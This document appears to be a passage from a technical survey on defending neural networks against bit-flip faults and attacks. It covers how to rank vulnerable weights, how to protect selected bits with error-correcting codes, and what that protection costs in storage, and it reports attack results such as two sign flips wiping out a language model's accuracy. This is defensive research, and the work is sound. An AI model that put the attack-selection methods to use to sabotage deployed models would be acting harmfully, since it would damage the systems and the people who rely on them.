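| Gradient | $\lvert g \rvert$ | one forward and one backward pass per batch of inputs | a sample of inputs, usually labelled |
| Gradient times weight | $\lvert wg \rvert$ | the same | the same |
| Magnitude | $\lvert w \rvert$ | reading each weight once | none |

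The 4-bit example network from the earlier sections shows how much the choice of score can matter. At input (1, 1), two of its eight weights, $w_6$ and $w_8$, are vulnerable to a single flip. The table gives three scores for each weight, using the margin between the two outputs in place of the loss. The gradient is the change in the margin when the stored integer changes by one step, and the last score is the gradient times the stored integer.

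| Weight | Magnitude | Gradient | Gradient times weight | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | no |
| $w_2$ | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | no |
| $w_3$ | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.043 | no |
| $w_4$ | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.100 | no |
| $w_5$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | no |
| $w_6$ | 0 | 0.143 | 0 | **yes** |
| $w_7$ | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | no |
| $w_8$ | 0.14 | 0.143 | 0.143 | **yes** |

Ranking by magnitude puts the two vulnerable weights, $w_6$ and $w_8$, last. Ranking by gradient times weight identifies $w_8$ but gives $w_6$ a score of zero, because $w_6$ is stored as 0. Only the plain gradient ranks both at the top. It suits this network because the weights are in two's complement, so flipping the sign bit moves each weight by 8 steps. The estimated damage is therefore 1.14 for $w_6$ and $w_8$ and 0.11 for $w_3$ and $w_4$. The intact margin is 0.14, so the estimate also separates the harmful flips from the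 harmless ones.

The gradient misses joint faults, though. It is zero for $w_1$ and $w_2$ because the neuron they feed is inactive, yet flipping both sign bits changes the class. One tiny network with a single input can't show which score works best in practice. Magnitude does far better in large trained networks than it does here.

### Magnitude in the early layers

In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) present Deep Neural Lesion (DNL), a method that ranks weights without using data or running the network. It sorts only the weights in the first ten layers, by absolute value. They developed it to show how easily a few sign flips can ruin a network, then used the same ranking to choose which weights to protect.

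In tests on 48 ImageNet classifiers (networks that sort photographs into a thousand categories), even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy for many of the networks. After just ten flips chosen by the ranking, 43 of the 48 lost more than 60% of their accuracy.

Restricting the choice to early layers can matter as much as choosing weights by size. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier, the largest weights are in late layers. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%, while flipping the largest in the first two layers reduced it by 93.9%. Galil and colleagues suggest that an error near the input does more harm because every later layer processes it.

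They justify the use of magnitude with an approximation from research on pruning, which removes unimportant weights to make a network smaller. Let $R$ be the loss, $\theta$ the list of weights, $g$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. A change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights then changes the loss by about

$$\Delta R \approx g^{\top}\Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta.$$

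Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero and the second term dominates. Flipping the sign of one weight $\theta_i$ changes it by $-2\theta_i$, which gives

$$\Delta R_i \approx 2\,\theta_i^2 H_{ii}.$$

If the curvature $H_{ii}$ is about the same for all weights in a layer, reversing the largest weights does the most damage. This assumption applies only within a layer, so the formula does not justify comparing weights from different layers. The formula is also an approximation for small changes, and reversing a large weight is not a small change. Support for the ranking therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

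A second version, 1P-DNL, adds one forward and one backward pass on a single random input. The gradient $g_i$ here belongs to the sum of the network's outputs, so the method needs no labels or real data. Each weight gets the score

$$S(\theta_i) = |\theta_i| + \left|\,g_i\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_i^2\theta_i^2\,\right|,$$

where $g_i^2$ stands in for the curvature. The second part comes from pruning and, strictly speaking, estimates the effect of doubling the weight, not reversing it. It helps all the same. In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, flipping the sign of the top weight by magnitude cost 6.6% of the accuracy, while flipping the top weight by the combined score cost 99.4%. Galil and colleagues also tried several scores from the pruning literature on the 48 networks. Some networks were more vulnerable to flips chosen by curvature and others to flips chosen by magnitude, and the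 combined score was the most reliable.

These results contradict Hong and colleagues, who concluded that a sign flip cannot do severe damage because it changes a typical weight by at most two. But they flipped only the top exponent bit in their ImageNet networks, so they could not have found harmful sign flips there.

The ranking scores each weight separately, but the damage from several flips does not simply add up. A convolutional layer consists of small groups of weights called kernels, each detecting a pattern such as an edge. If a kernel multiplies the inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ by the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$, flipping the signs of both weights changes its output by $-2(w_ix_i + w_jx_j)$, and the two terms can cancel. In MobileNetV3, another compact classifier, two flips reduced accuracy by 81%. A third flip in the same kernel as the second lowered the reduction to 47%, while a third flip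 in a different kernel raised it to 94%. DNL therefore selects at most one weight per kernel when it predicts damage. An engineer choosing weights to protect should probably drop that rule, because any skipped weight might be harmful when flipped alone.

### How well the ranking protects

Galil and colleagues tested the ranking as a defence against the Bit-Flip Attack, an older method that searches for harmful bits with gradients. They protected a share of the weights, allowed the attack up to ten flips and ran it three times for each number of flips. The table gives the average share of the original accuracy that the network lost:

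| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

Protecting just 250 weights in ResNet-50 cut the damage by more than half, as did protecting 900 in ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier. That is a strong result for a ranking made without using any images. However, two of the paper's claims are stronger than its table supports. One is that protecting 0.001% of the weights halves the damage in both ResNets, but in ResNet-18 the damage fell by only a third. The other is that protecting 1% nullifies the attack on every model, though MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy with 30,000 weights protected.

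Galil and colleagues also don't say whether their attack uses any of its ten flips on protected weights. If it does, the remaining damage understates what an attacker who avoids those weights could do.

The paper announces an expanded evaluation of other attack strategies in its appendix, but the evaluation reported there is a stress test with random flips. Galil and colleagues took 16 networks that lose at least half their accuracy when 100,000 randomly chosen sign bits flip. They protected between 1% and 20% of the sign bits, starting with the largest weights, and found that protecting even a small share greatly reduced the damage. Protecting a random 20% barely helped.

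The failure of random protection is unsurprising, since about 80,000 of the 100,000 flips still reach unprotected weights. Protecting the largest 1% of weights blocks only about 1,000 flips, so if that greatly reduces the damage, flips in a small group of large weights must cause most of it. This is good evidence that ranking weights by magnitude helps against accidental sign flips in networks of this kind. But it is weak evidence about targeted attacks, because a random flip is unlikely to hit a rare vulnerable weight that the ranking missed.

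Engineers working with quantised networks should be careful with these numbers. The paper reports almost identical results for several networks in two places, once as 8-bit and once as full-precision, so it is unclear which format the results describe. This matters because a ranking that suits one format can fail in the other, as the example network shows.

### Choosing whole layers

A checksum or hash normally covers a block of weights, so engineers often have to choose layers instead of single weights. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, score each weight $p$ by the damage they expect from reversing its sign:

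$$S(p) = \left(p \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial p}\right)^2,$$

where $L$ is the loss. A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores. They chose five because the Bit-Flip Attack, on average, hit no layer more than about five times. The loss comes from 20 training images per class, which means 200 images for a task with ten classes and 20,000 for ImageNet. The work is one forward and one backward pass over those images.

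This weight score is close to the one behind DNL. Replacing the curvature $H_{ii}$ in $2\theta_i^2H_{ii}$ with $g_i^2$, as 1P-DNL does, gives $2\theta_i^2g_i^2$, which is twice HASHTAG's score. The methods differ mainly in that DNL puts extra emphasis on weight magnitude and ranks only early layers, while HASHTAG uses real data to rank all layers.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar attacked each of six 8-bit networks 50 times, continuing each attack until the accuracy fell below random guessing. They then counted how many of the top-ranked layers they had to hash to detect every attack:

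| Network | Layers | Average number of flips per attack | Hashed layers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 |
| ResNet20 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| ResNet34 | 37 | 9 | 3 |
| ResNet18 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 |

An attack counts as detected if at least one of its flips lands in a hashed layer. An attack with 90 flips is more likely to hit the top layer at least once than an attack with three, which probably explains much of the pattern in the table.

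The small numbers in the last column are therefore enough for a system that reloads all its weights after any alarm, but too low for one that repairs only the weights it covers, because detecting one flip doesn't undo the others. To detect every flip, Javaheripi and Koushanfar needed seven of the 21 layers in ResNet18 and eight of the 20 in ResNet20.

The attack in these tests also uses gradients to find its targets, so it tends to pick the layers that a gradient-based score ranks highly. In *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2024) object that an attack based on magnitude would hit other layers, because a large weight can have a small gradient and vice versa. They suggest keeping HASHTAG's design but adding a layer score based on magnitude.

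Their own method scores each filter, which is the set of weights in a convolutional layer that produces one output channel. For a filter $F$ with $n$ weights, the score is

$$I(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{w \in F} w^2}.$$

Like plain magnitude, this score requires no data. Dividing by $n$ favours small filters, because the square root of the sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. A filter in the first layer of a typical image classifier has 27 weights, while a filter that reads 256 channels has 2,304. If their weights are equally large, the first filter scores about nine times higher. Early layers usually have smaller filters, so the score, like DNL, tends to favour those layers.

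The objection is plausible, but Ghavami and colleagues did not test their attack against HASHTAG. They also describe HASHTAG's measure as gradient-based, although it multiplies the gradient by the weight and so partly accounts for magnitude. A layer of large weights scores low only if their gradients are close to zero.

The DNL defence test gives some indirect evidence of how well magnitude and gradient scores agree, because it tests a magnitude ranking against a gradient-based attack. The ranking covered most of the attack's targets in three networks but not in MobileNet-V2, so how much the two kinds of score overlap depends on the network. An engineer can hedge by hashing the top layers from both rankings. This at most doubles the number of layers to hash, and it adds fewer layers when the rankings agree.

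### Language models

Galil and colleagues also applied their rankings to three language models trained to reason step by step, and scored them on 50 mathematics problems. Two sign flips in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, reduced its accuracy from 78% to zero. This model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many subnetworks. The two flips were in different subnetworks. Flipping 27 random sign bits in the model's first five blocks of layers lowered its accuracy to 70%.

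The best part of the network to search differed between models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and in Nemotron Nano, which has 8 billion weights, the ranking worked best when restricted to the first five blocks. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, 30 flips chosen from those blocks reduced accuracy by only 2.3%, while 14 chosen from the whole model reduced it to zero. A defence that protected only the early blocks would have left those 14 weights exposed, and an engineer could not have discovered this from the weights' magnitudes.

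Exponent bits are a bigger problem. In all three models, flipping the top exponent bit of one selected weight reduced accuracy to zero, and flipping the same bit in one random weight reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%. This fits the earlier finding that about half the weights in floating-point image classifiers are vulnerable. The exponent bits of all weights need protection where random flips do this much damage.

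Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, compared five ways of choosing bits in three older language models. They flipped the top 64 bits from each, one at a time, in 8-bit weights and measured accuracy on 1,140 multiple-choice questions. Without repeating the search, they then flipped the same positions in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and are built on these language models.

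Besides DNL and 1P-DNL, they used three methods that need text samples. GDF searches for weights connected to unusually large neuron outputs. AttentionBreaker uses an evolutionary search, and progressive bit search is the gradient-based method behind the Bit-Flip Attack. The table shows how many of the 64 bits make the model lose at least 10% of its accuracy when flipped alone. Ranges cover the three vision-language models built on each language model.

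| Method | Llama-2-7B | Vision models built on it | Gemma-2-2B | Vision models built on it | Mistral-7B | Vision models built on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1P-DNL | 12 | 9–12 | 0 | 0–1 | 13 | 12–19 |
| GDF | 5 | 4–5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1–2 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 62–64 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5–11 | 45 | 39–46 |

No method is best for every model. Nearly all the bits AttentionBreaker identified in two of the models were damaging, but it found no damaging bits in Gemma, where only progressive bit search found any. An engineer who tried only AttentionBreaker on Gemma could have wrongly concluded that no single bit flip can harm it.

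The damage in Llama-2-7B is also worse than the accuracy figures suggest. For 63 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits, the model lost between 10% and 50% of its accuracy. The intact model answered only 47% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model reduced to pure guessing would lose 47% of its original accuracy and still fall in that range. Other measurements point to a collapse, since 61 of the 64 flips left the model almost unable to predict ordinary text.

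DNL's poor results seem to conflict with the two flips that ruined Qwen3-30B-A3B. The models differ, and Wang and colleagues flipped each bit alone, but the storage format may also matter. DNL assumes that a flip reverses the weight's sign. In 8-bit two's complement, flipping the sign bit of a very large weight instead moves it close to zero, which is often a milder change. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation. An engineer with a quantised language model should check DNL on that model in its stored format before relying on it.

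The locations carried over well, even though further training had changed the weights and the step sizes differed. Every bit that AttentionBreaker selected in Llama-2-7B also did serious damage in all three vision-language models built on it, and most of the other counts changed little. For defence, a list computed once for a public model is a sensible starting point for models derived from it, but it isn't complete, because the counts rose in a few cases.

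Accuracy also fails to capture some changes in behaviour. When flipped, at least 14 of the bits that progressive bit search chose in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, although accuracy fell by less than 10%. A score based on accuracy would rate these flips as nearly harmless, so an engineer who cares about such behaviour has to measure it separately.

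### Deciding where to stop

A ranking has no natural cut-off, unlike a list computed by proof. The last protected weight and the first unprotected one may have similar scores, and neither score sets a limit on the damage. In the 4-bit network, gradient times weight gives the vulnerable $w_6$ the same score as four harmless weights, so any cut-off above zero would leave it unprotected.

Testing the unprotected weights cannot restore the guarantee either, though it can help an engineer estimate the risk from accidental bit flips. If the engineer flips 3,000 randomly chosen unprotected bits, one at a time, without harm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the unprotected bits is harmful. That may be good enough against radiation. But an attacker needs only one harmful bit, and ResNet-50 has about 200 million bits when stored with 8 bits per weight, so up to 200,000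 harmful bits could remain.

The cut-off therefore has to come from measurements of the damage that remains as the protected share grows. A reasonable procedure looks like this:

1. Decide how much damage is tolerable and how many flips the defence must withstand. Both numbers should come from the application and the hardware, before anyone sees the results.
2. Protect the top 0.001% of weights, then 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and so on. At each level, flip only unprotected bits and measure the damage.
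3. Plot one curve for random flips and another for flips chosen by a search. The search has to start afresh at each level, because an attacker can search again around a protected list.
4. Record the worst run at each level as well as the average, and use inputs that played no part in computing the ranking.
5. Choose the smallest share at which the worst damage is tolerable and stays tolerable at higher levels. One good measurement is not enough, because several flips can partly cancel and make a network look safer than it is.

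The search in step 3 should use a different score from the one that produced the ranking. If the same gradients are used to select both the weights to protect and the weights to attack, the curve will fall quickly but reveal little about attacks on weights chosen another way. Searching with several scores also helps find harmful weights that the ranking missed, which the engineer can then add to the list.

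The DNL defence test gives a rough version of such a curve, with only two levels of protection. If the tolerable loss is 5% of the original accuracy, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 meet the target on average with 1% of weights protected, but not with 0.001%. The right cut-off for ResNet-50 could be anywhere between 250 and 250,000 weights, and measurements at 0.01% and 0.1% would narrow that range considerably. These results are for ten flips, so the curve would have to be measured again for a graphics card where an attacker can cause many more.

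For MobileNet-V2, neither level is enough, and the remaining 44% loss doesn't show how much more the engineer would have to protect. But the network has only about 3 million weights. At 8 bits each, a standard SECDED code over all of them would add less than half a megabyte, so protecting every weight may well be easier than finding the right cut-off.

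## Choosing which bits of each weight to protect

Some bits in a stored number contribute so little to its value that flipping them is harmless in almost any weight. An engineer can therefore protect only the dangerous bits, either in every weight or just in the weights identified as vulnerable.

### Integers

In two's complement, flipping bit $j$, counting from 0 at the low end, changes the stored integer by $2^j$, whatever the other bits are. If an error-correcting code protects all but the lowest $k$ bits, flips in the unprotected bits can change the integer by at most $2^k - 1$. For an 8-bit weight with the top four bits protected, the maximum change is 15, compared with 128 for a flip of the sign bit.

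This limit also makes proofs easier. If a weight is 85 and its top four bits cannot change, it stays between 80 and 95 however many of its other bits flip. BFAVerifier could analyse that narrow interval instead of the much wider ones it normally needs.

In the 4-bit example network, both flips that break the decision at (1, 1) are sign flips. If the eight sign bits are protected, the network chooses class 1 at this input even if all the other 24 bits are corrupted. This is because $h_1$ stays at zero, $w_6$ cannot become negative and $w_8$ cannot become positive, so the first output is never lower than the second. The same mask fails at (−1, 1), where flipping the bit worth 4 in $w_1$ turns −7 into −3, which switches off $h_1$ and changes the class.

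### Floating-point numbers

Three floating-point formats matter here. BF16 is a 16-bit format with the same exponent range as FP32, and many language models use it.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much one bit flip can change a number $x$. A sign flip changes it by exactly $2|x|$. Flipping one fraction bit changes it by at most $|x|/2$, and flipping every fraction bit changes it by less than $|x|$. An exponent bit with place value $2^p$ multiplies $x$ by $2^{2^p}$ when it flips from 0 to 1, and divides $x$ by the same factor when it flips from 1 to 0. Only an exponent bit flipping from 0 to 1 can produce an error larger than $2|x|$.

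For the weight 0.046875 in BF16, single flips give:

| Flipped bit | Direction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 to 1 | −0.047 |
| Exponent bit worth 128 | 0 to 1 | $1.6 \times 10^{37}$ |
| Exponent bit worth 64 | 1 to 0 | $2.5 \times 10^{-21}$ |
| Exponent bit worth 32 | 1 to 0 | $1.1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| Exponent bit worth 16 | 1 to 0 | 0.0000007 |
| Exponent bit worth 8 | 1 to 0 | 0.00018 |
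| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Exponent bit worth 2 | 1 to 0 | 0.012 |
| Exponent bit worth 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.094 |
| Highest fraction bit | 1 to 0 | 0.031 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 to 1 | 0.0471 |

The top exponent bit has the largest effect on a weight's magnitude. In all three formats, a number is smaller than 2 in absolute value as long as this bit is 0. If all the original weights are below 2 in absolute value, protecting this one bit in each of them prevents extremely large values. Flips in other bits can still raise a weight from 0.05 to nearly 2, a fortyfold increase, so this protection may not be enough when many bits flip.

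Ko and colleagues tested each bit position separately in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model in BF16. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no significant effect until about one in 100,000 of the bits at the chosen position was wrong. For the top exponent bit, one in 100 billion was enough to reduce ten of 100 runs to nearly the level of guessing. That rate produces about 1.5 flips per run, so roughly one flip in sixteen ruined a run. But the flips could land on any of about a billion weights or 156 billion values computed during the run, so more than 99% of them missed the weights.

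A flip in the sign bit or the highest fraction bit changes a single floating-point value a lot, but Ko and colleagues' model tolerated thousands of times more of these flips than exponent flips. These measurements also weaken their objection that protecting only the "important" bits is fragile because the other flips still change the value so much.

The number of exponent bits also matters. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) finds that the worst-case mean squared error of a floating-point weight under random bit flips grows doubly exponentially with the number of exponent bits. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) tests language models with faults in their computations and finds that they recover best with quantised integers, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. FP32 and BF16 both have 8 exponent bits, so exponent width cannot explain the difference between them. A more likely reason is that a random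 flip has a one-in-two chance of hitting the exponent in BF16, compared with one in four in FP32.

### How many low bits can go unprotected

In the AMD study, accepted at the computer architecture conference MICRO 2026, Mubarik and colleagues looked for the point at which fraction bits start to matter. They tested 16 models, including image generators, language models, image classifiers and a speech recogniser, in FP16, BF16 and FP32. Their main tests flipped the same bit position in every number at once. No real fault does this, but it isolates the effect of the position.

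A position counted as safe if the model's quality stayed within a bound:

| Task | Bound |
|---|---|
| Text generation | Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rises by at most 1% |
| Classification | Accuracy falls by at most 1 percentage point |
| Speech recognition | The share of wrong words rises by at most 1 percentage point |
| Image generation | Fidelity to the undisturbed image drops by no more than 5 decibels from one position to the next |

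The bound for images limits the jump between neighbouring positions, not the total loss, so the summary claim that quality falls by less than 1% doesn't strictly apply to image generators. Mubarik and colleagues repeated the FP16 and BF16 tests with limits of 3 and 6 decibels on the total loss and got the same thresholds, but a limit of 1 decibel left fewer bits unprotected.

The table shows how many of the lowest fraction bits could be left unprotected in every tested model. The last two columns are for particle strikes that flip two or three neighbouring bits.

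| Format | Single flips | Two neighbouring bits | Three neighbouring bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 6 of 10 | at least 5 | at least 4 |
| BF16 | 4 of 7 | at least 3 | at least 2 |
| FP32 | 15 of 23 | at least 14 | at least 13 |

Upsets that flip several bits do little more harm than single flips because the highest flipped bit causes most of the damage. An upset confined to the safe bits has no effect. If it extends beyond them, it is about as harmful as a single flip of the highest bit it reaches.

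All three thresholds come from image generators. The FP32 threshold is less certain because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the two most sensitive models in the other formats, ran out of memory in the FP32 test. In FP16, language models tolerated flips in the lowest 9 or 10 bits, and several classifiers tolerated flips in the lowest 11 or more, which include the whole 10-bit fraction and at least one exponent bit.

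Mubarik and colleagues therefore propose three tiers for FP16. An engineer can leave 6 bits unprotected for any of the models, 9 for language models and speech recognition, and 10 for classifiers and the more robust language models. These are 37.5%, 56.25% and 62.5% of the 16 bits, which the paper presents as savings in error correction.

### What the thresholds say about stored weights

Most of these flips hit intermediate results, mainly attention scores, rather than weights. Attention scores determine how strongly one word or image patch influences another. The hardware design that Mubarik and colleagues propose also applies only to computed values and keeps full error correction for weights.

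They report that sign flips in stored weights raised the perplexity of Llama-3 8B from about 5 to about 130,000. They add that weights also tolerate errors in their low fraction bits, but they leave a protection scheme for weights to future work. The values 6, 4 and 15 are therefore not established as thresholds for weights. An attention score passes through an exponential function, while a weight multiplies an input, so the same relative error can have different consequences.

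Measuring the thresholds for weights takes little work, because a 16-bit format needs only 16 tests. For each bit position, the engineer flips that bit in every weight, runs the test set and then restores the weights.

In a similar but harsher test, Raghapur and Stamp (2026), in *On the Effect of Bit-Level Parameter Perturbations in Machine Learning*, flipped all of the $k$ lowest bits together in every 32-bit weight of small networks that detect Android malware. One of these, a recurrent network with 64 hidden units, lost virtually no accuracy until $k$ reached 22, and then its accuracy fell quickly to near guessing. Flipping the lowest 21 bits can change a weight by almost a quarter of its size. This is direct evidence that stored weights tolerate errors in most of the fraction, though results from a small network with only two classes to tell apart are weak evidence about an image generator.

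### A code with three levels of protection

Mubarik and colleagues used their thresholds to design a code that protects some bits more strongly than others, an approach known as unequal error protection. Each codeword holds 128 data bits (eight 16-bit numbers or four 32-bit ones) and 8 check bits. The code is designed to correct one flip and detect two among the sign and exponent bits. It corrects one flip among the upper fraction bits and leaves the lowest fraction bits unprotected.

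The usual SECDED design identifies each bit by a pattern with an odd number of failed checks, so an even number signals a double error. The graded code keeps the odd patterns for sign and exponent bits and assigns the even ones to upper fraction bits. It therefore needs only 8 check bits for 128 data bits, while ordinary SECDED needs 9. The circuit that computes and verifies the check bits is 27.8% smaller than the one for uniform SECDED.

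The drawback is that an even pattern is now ambiguous, because two flipped exponent bits can look exactly like one flipped fraction bit. The decoder then changes a correct fraction bit, leaves both exponent bits wrong and gives no warning. Mubarik and colleagues accept this for random faults, because two independent flips rarely hit the same codeword together. They see a higher risk when a memory cell is stuck at one value, and they describe an extra check bit that restores the detection of double errors. That bit is probably worth adding for stored weights that an attacker can reach with Rowhammer.

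A code that corrects only one error per codeword would also fail if neighbouring bits in a codeword flipped together, so the design spreads adjacent memory cells over different codewords. A small upset then flips at most one bit in each codeword. In a model of on-chip memory, this raised the share of correctable two-bit upsets from 52% to 100%.

The savings of 37.5% to 62.5% are the share of data bits left unprotected. They don't reduce storage, because the memory still holds 136 bits for every 128 bits of data in every tier. The practical gains are the smaller circuit and about 17% less energy per read in BF16. The energy saving comes from running the memory for the less important bits at a lower voltage. The split memory takes up about 4% more area.

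### A separate mask for each layer

An earlier scheme does apply to stored weights and lets the choice of bits vary between layers. Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020), in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, give each layer a bit mask, a row of 0s and 1s that marks the protected positions. All weights in a layer share the same mask. With 32-bit weights there are more than four billion possible masks per layer, so they search for good ones with reinforcement learning, which improves choices by trial and reward:

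1. A small neural network goes through the layers in order. For each one, it receives the layer's dimensions and the mask chosen for the previous layer, and it proposes a mask.
2. The procedure flips 1% of the unprotected bits at random and measures the classifier's accuracy.
3. The reward is the accuracy minus the original accuracy, with a penalty if the check bits take up more or less space than planned. Exceeding the target costs far more than falling short of it.
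4. The small network adjusts its proposals to earn a higher reward, and the cycle repeats until the results stop improving.

Huang and colleagues measure the space for check bits as a share of the space for the weights:

$$r = \frac{\text{protected bits}}{\text{all weight bits}} \times \frac{\text{check bits per codeword}}{\text{data bits per codeword}}.$$

An error rate of 1% requires a much stronger code than SECDED. For 32-bit weights, the paper uses one that adds 1,469 check bits to 6,722 data bits and corrects up to 115 flips per codeword. Protecting every weight bit this way would give $r$ = 21.9%.

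For ResNet-18 with 32-bit floating-point weights, protecting the same number of top bits in every layer kept accuracy high down to $r$ = 4.5%. The searched masks lowered this limit by 14.3%, to 3.9%. By the formula, these limits correspond to about 6.6 and 5.7 protected bits per weight, so most of the saving comes from protecting only the top bits, and the search adds a modest amount.

In several layers, the masks skipped the third and fourth bits of the weight, even though these are high exponent bits, and protected the fifth, sixth and seventh instead. The skipped bits are already 1 in most weights, so protecting them gains little. Huang and colleagues confirmed the choice by adding errors to bits that only one of two selection methods had chosen. Errors in bits chosen only by the free mask ruined the accuracy, while errors in bits chosen only by a top-bits rule hardly affected it.

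With 8-bit weights, free masks, which can protect any bits, had no clear advantage, and always protecting the top bits sometimes worked better. These weights store the sign and magnitude separately, so flipping the sign bit turns 3 into −3, rather than −125 as in two's complement. A mask found for one integer format should therefore not be reused for the other.

### Masks compared with lists of weights

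A mask takes almost no space. ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, so one 32-bit mask per layer takes 672 bits in total. By comparison, a list of 1% of the weights in ResNet-50 takes 0.8 megabytes, because it contains 250,000 addresses of about 25 bits each. A mask also selects the same bit positions in every weight of a layer, and hardware can exploit this regularity. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) proposes storing all bits of the same position together, in a bit plane, so that the memory controller can apply its strongest code only to the critical planes.

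The disadvantage of a mask is that it also protects harmless weights. The sign bits alone make up 12.5% of the bits in an 8-bit network, while the proven lists for a single image contained less than 1% of the small digit classifiers' parameters.

Choosing a mask by measured average accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a given property of the network will hold. Flipping one bit position in every number is a severe test but not the worst case, because some errors push an output up and others push it down. An attacker could flip only the bits that push the output in the same direction. A threshold taken from 16 models may also be too generous for another model.

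With a proven list, an engineer can protect only some bits of each weight and keep the guarantee. If the fault budget allows one flip in one parameter, the engineer runs the reachability analysis separately on each possible flip in each listed weight, then protects only the bits whose flips the analysis cannot prove harmless. For $w_8$ in the 4-bit network at (1, 1), that leaves only the sign bit to protect. A list of 27 eight-bit weights needs 216 extra runs, compared with the tens of thousands it took to produce the list.

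This shortcut fails if several bits of a weight can flip together, as the double flip in $w_1$ showed. The engineer then has to analyze every combination of flips that the mask leaves possible, and should protect the whole weight if they cannot prove all of those combinations harmless.

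## Attaching checksums and error-correcting codes to the selected weights

After choosing which weights and bits to protect, an engineer must still decide where to store the check data, when to verify it and how the system should respond to an error. The overhead depends on how many weights are selected and where they lie in memory.

### The price of a list

The largest digit classifier in the BFAVerifier experiments has 6.06 million 8-bit parameters, which take up 6.06 megabytes. Protecting the whole network with SECDED takes one check byte for every eight weights, or about 758 kilobytes.

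The simplest way to protect a single weight is to keep a spare copy and write it back before each use. The copy takes one byte, but the weight's address must be stored too. An address among 6.06 million positions needs 23 bits, in practice three bytes, so each listed weight takes four bytes. SECDED on the whole network takes an eighth of a byte per weight, so selection saves storage only if the list contains less than 1/32 of the weights, or about 3%.

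| Protection | Extra storage |
|---|---|
| SECDED on all weights | 758 kB |
| Spare copy and address for 1% of weights | 242 kB |
| Spare copy and address for 0.1% of weights | 24 kB |
| SECDED on 1% of weights, stored side by side | 7.6 kB |

Addresses take up three quarters of the storage needed for a spare copy. Using a bitmap instead, with one bit per weight to mark the listed ones, doesn't solve this because the bitmap takes 758 kB, as much as the check bits for the entire network.

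A spare copy helps only if it is more reliable than the original. It can be stored in a small on-chip memory that Rowhammer cannot reach, or the engineer can put SECDED on the table of copies, which raises the storage needed for 1% of the weights to 273 kB. The addresses need the same protection. If a bit in an address flips, the system overwrites a correct weight with another weight's value, which can change it in ways that no bit flip within the fault budget could.

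Protecting only selected weights saves little memory in small networks. For the ACAS Xu network tested under three rules, the merged list had between 266 and 373 of about 13,300 parameters. Two-byte addresses are enough here, so copies and addresses take roughly 800 to 1,100 bytes, which is less than a kilobyte below the 1,660 or so that SECDED on every parameter would take.

### Scattered weights touch much of the memory

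Hardware rarely handles weights one at a time. A processor typically reads memory in lines of 64 bytes, and a row of DRAM often holds 8 kilobytes. If the system can only protect whole units, a single listed weight brings all its neighbours with it. When a share $p$ of the weights is on the list, at random positions, a unit of $s$ weights contains at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^s$:

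| Unit | Weights in it | Units affected, 1% listed | Units affected, 0.1% listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED codeword | 8 | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Memory line | 64 | 47% | 6% |
| Checksum group | 512 | 99.4% | 40% |
| DRAM row | 8,192 | 100% | 99.97% |

When 1% of the weights are listed, nearly half of all memory lines need special treatment. If the same weights were stored side by side, they would fill only 1% of the lines. Placing the listed weights in a separate, more reliable memory chip has the same problem when the system can only move whole rows.

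Real lists of vulnerable weights are less scattered than this, because the weights tend to cluster in certain layers. The random case is still a useful warning, because an engineer who plans to protect 1% of the network may end up protecting half of it.

### Reordering the network

*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by rearranging the network. The neurons in a hidden layer can be put in any order without changing the output, apart from possible rounding differences, as long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights.

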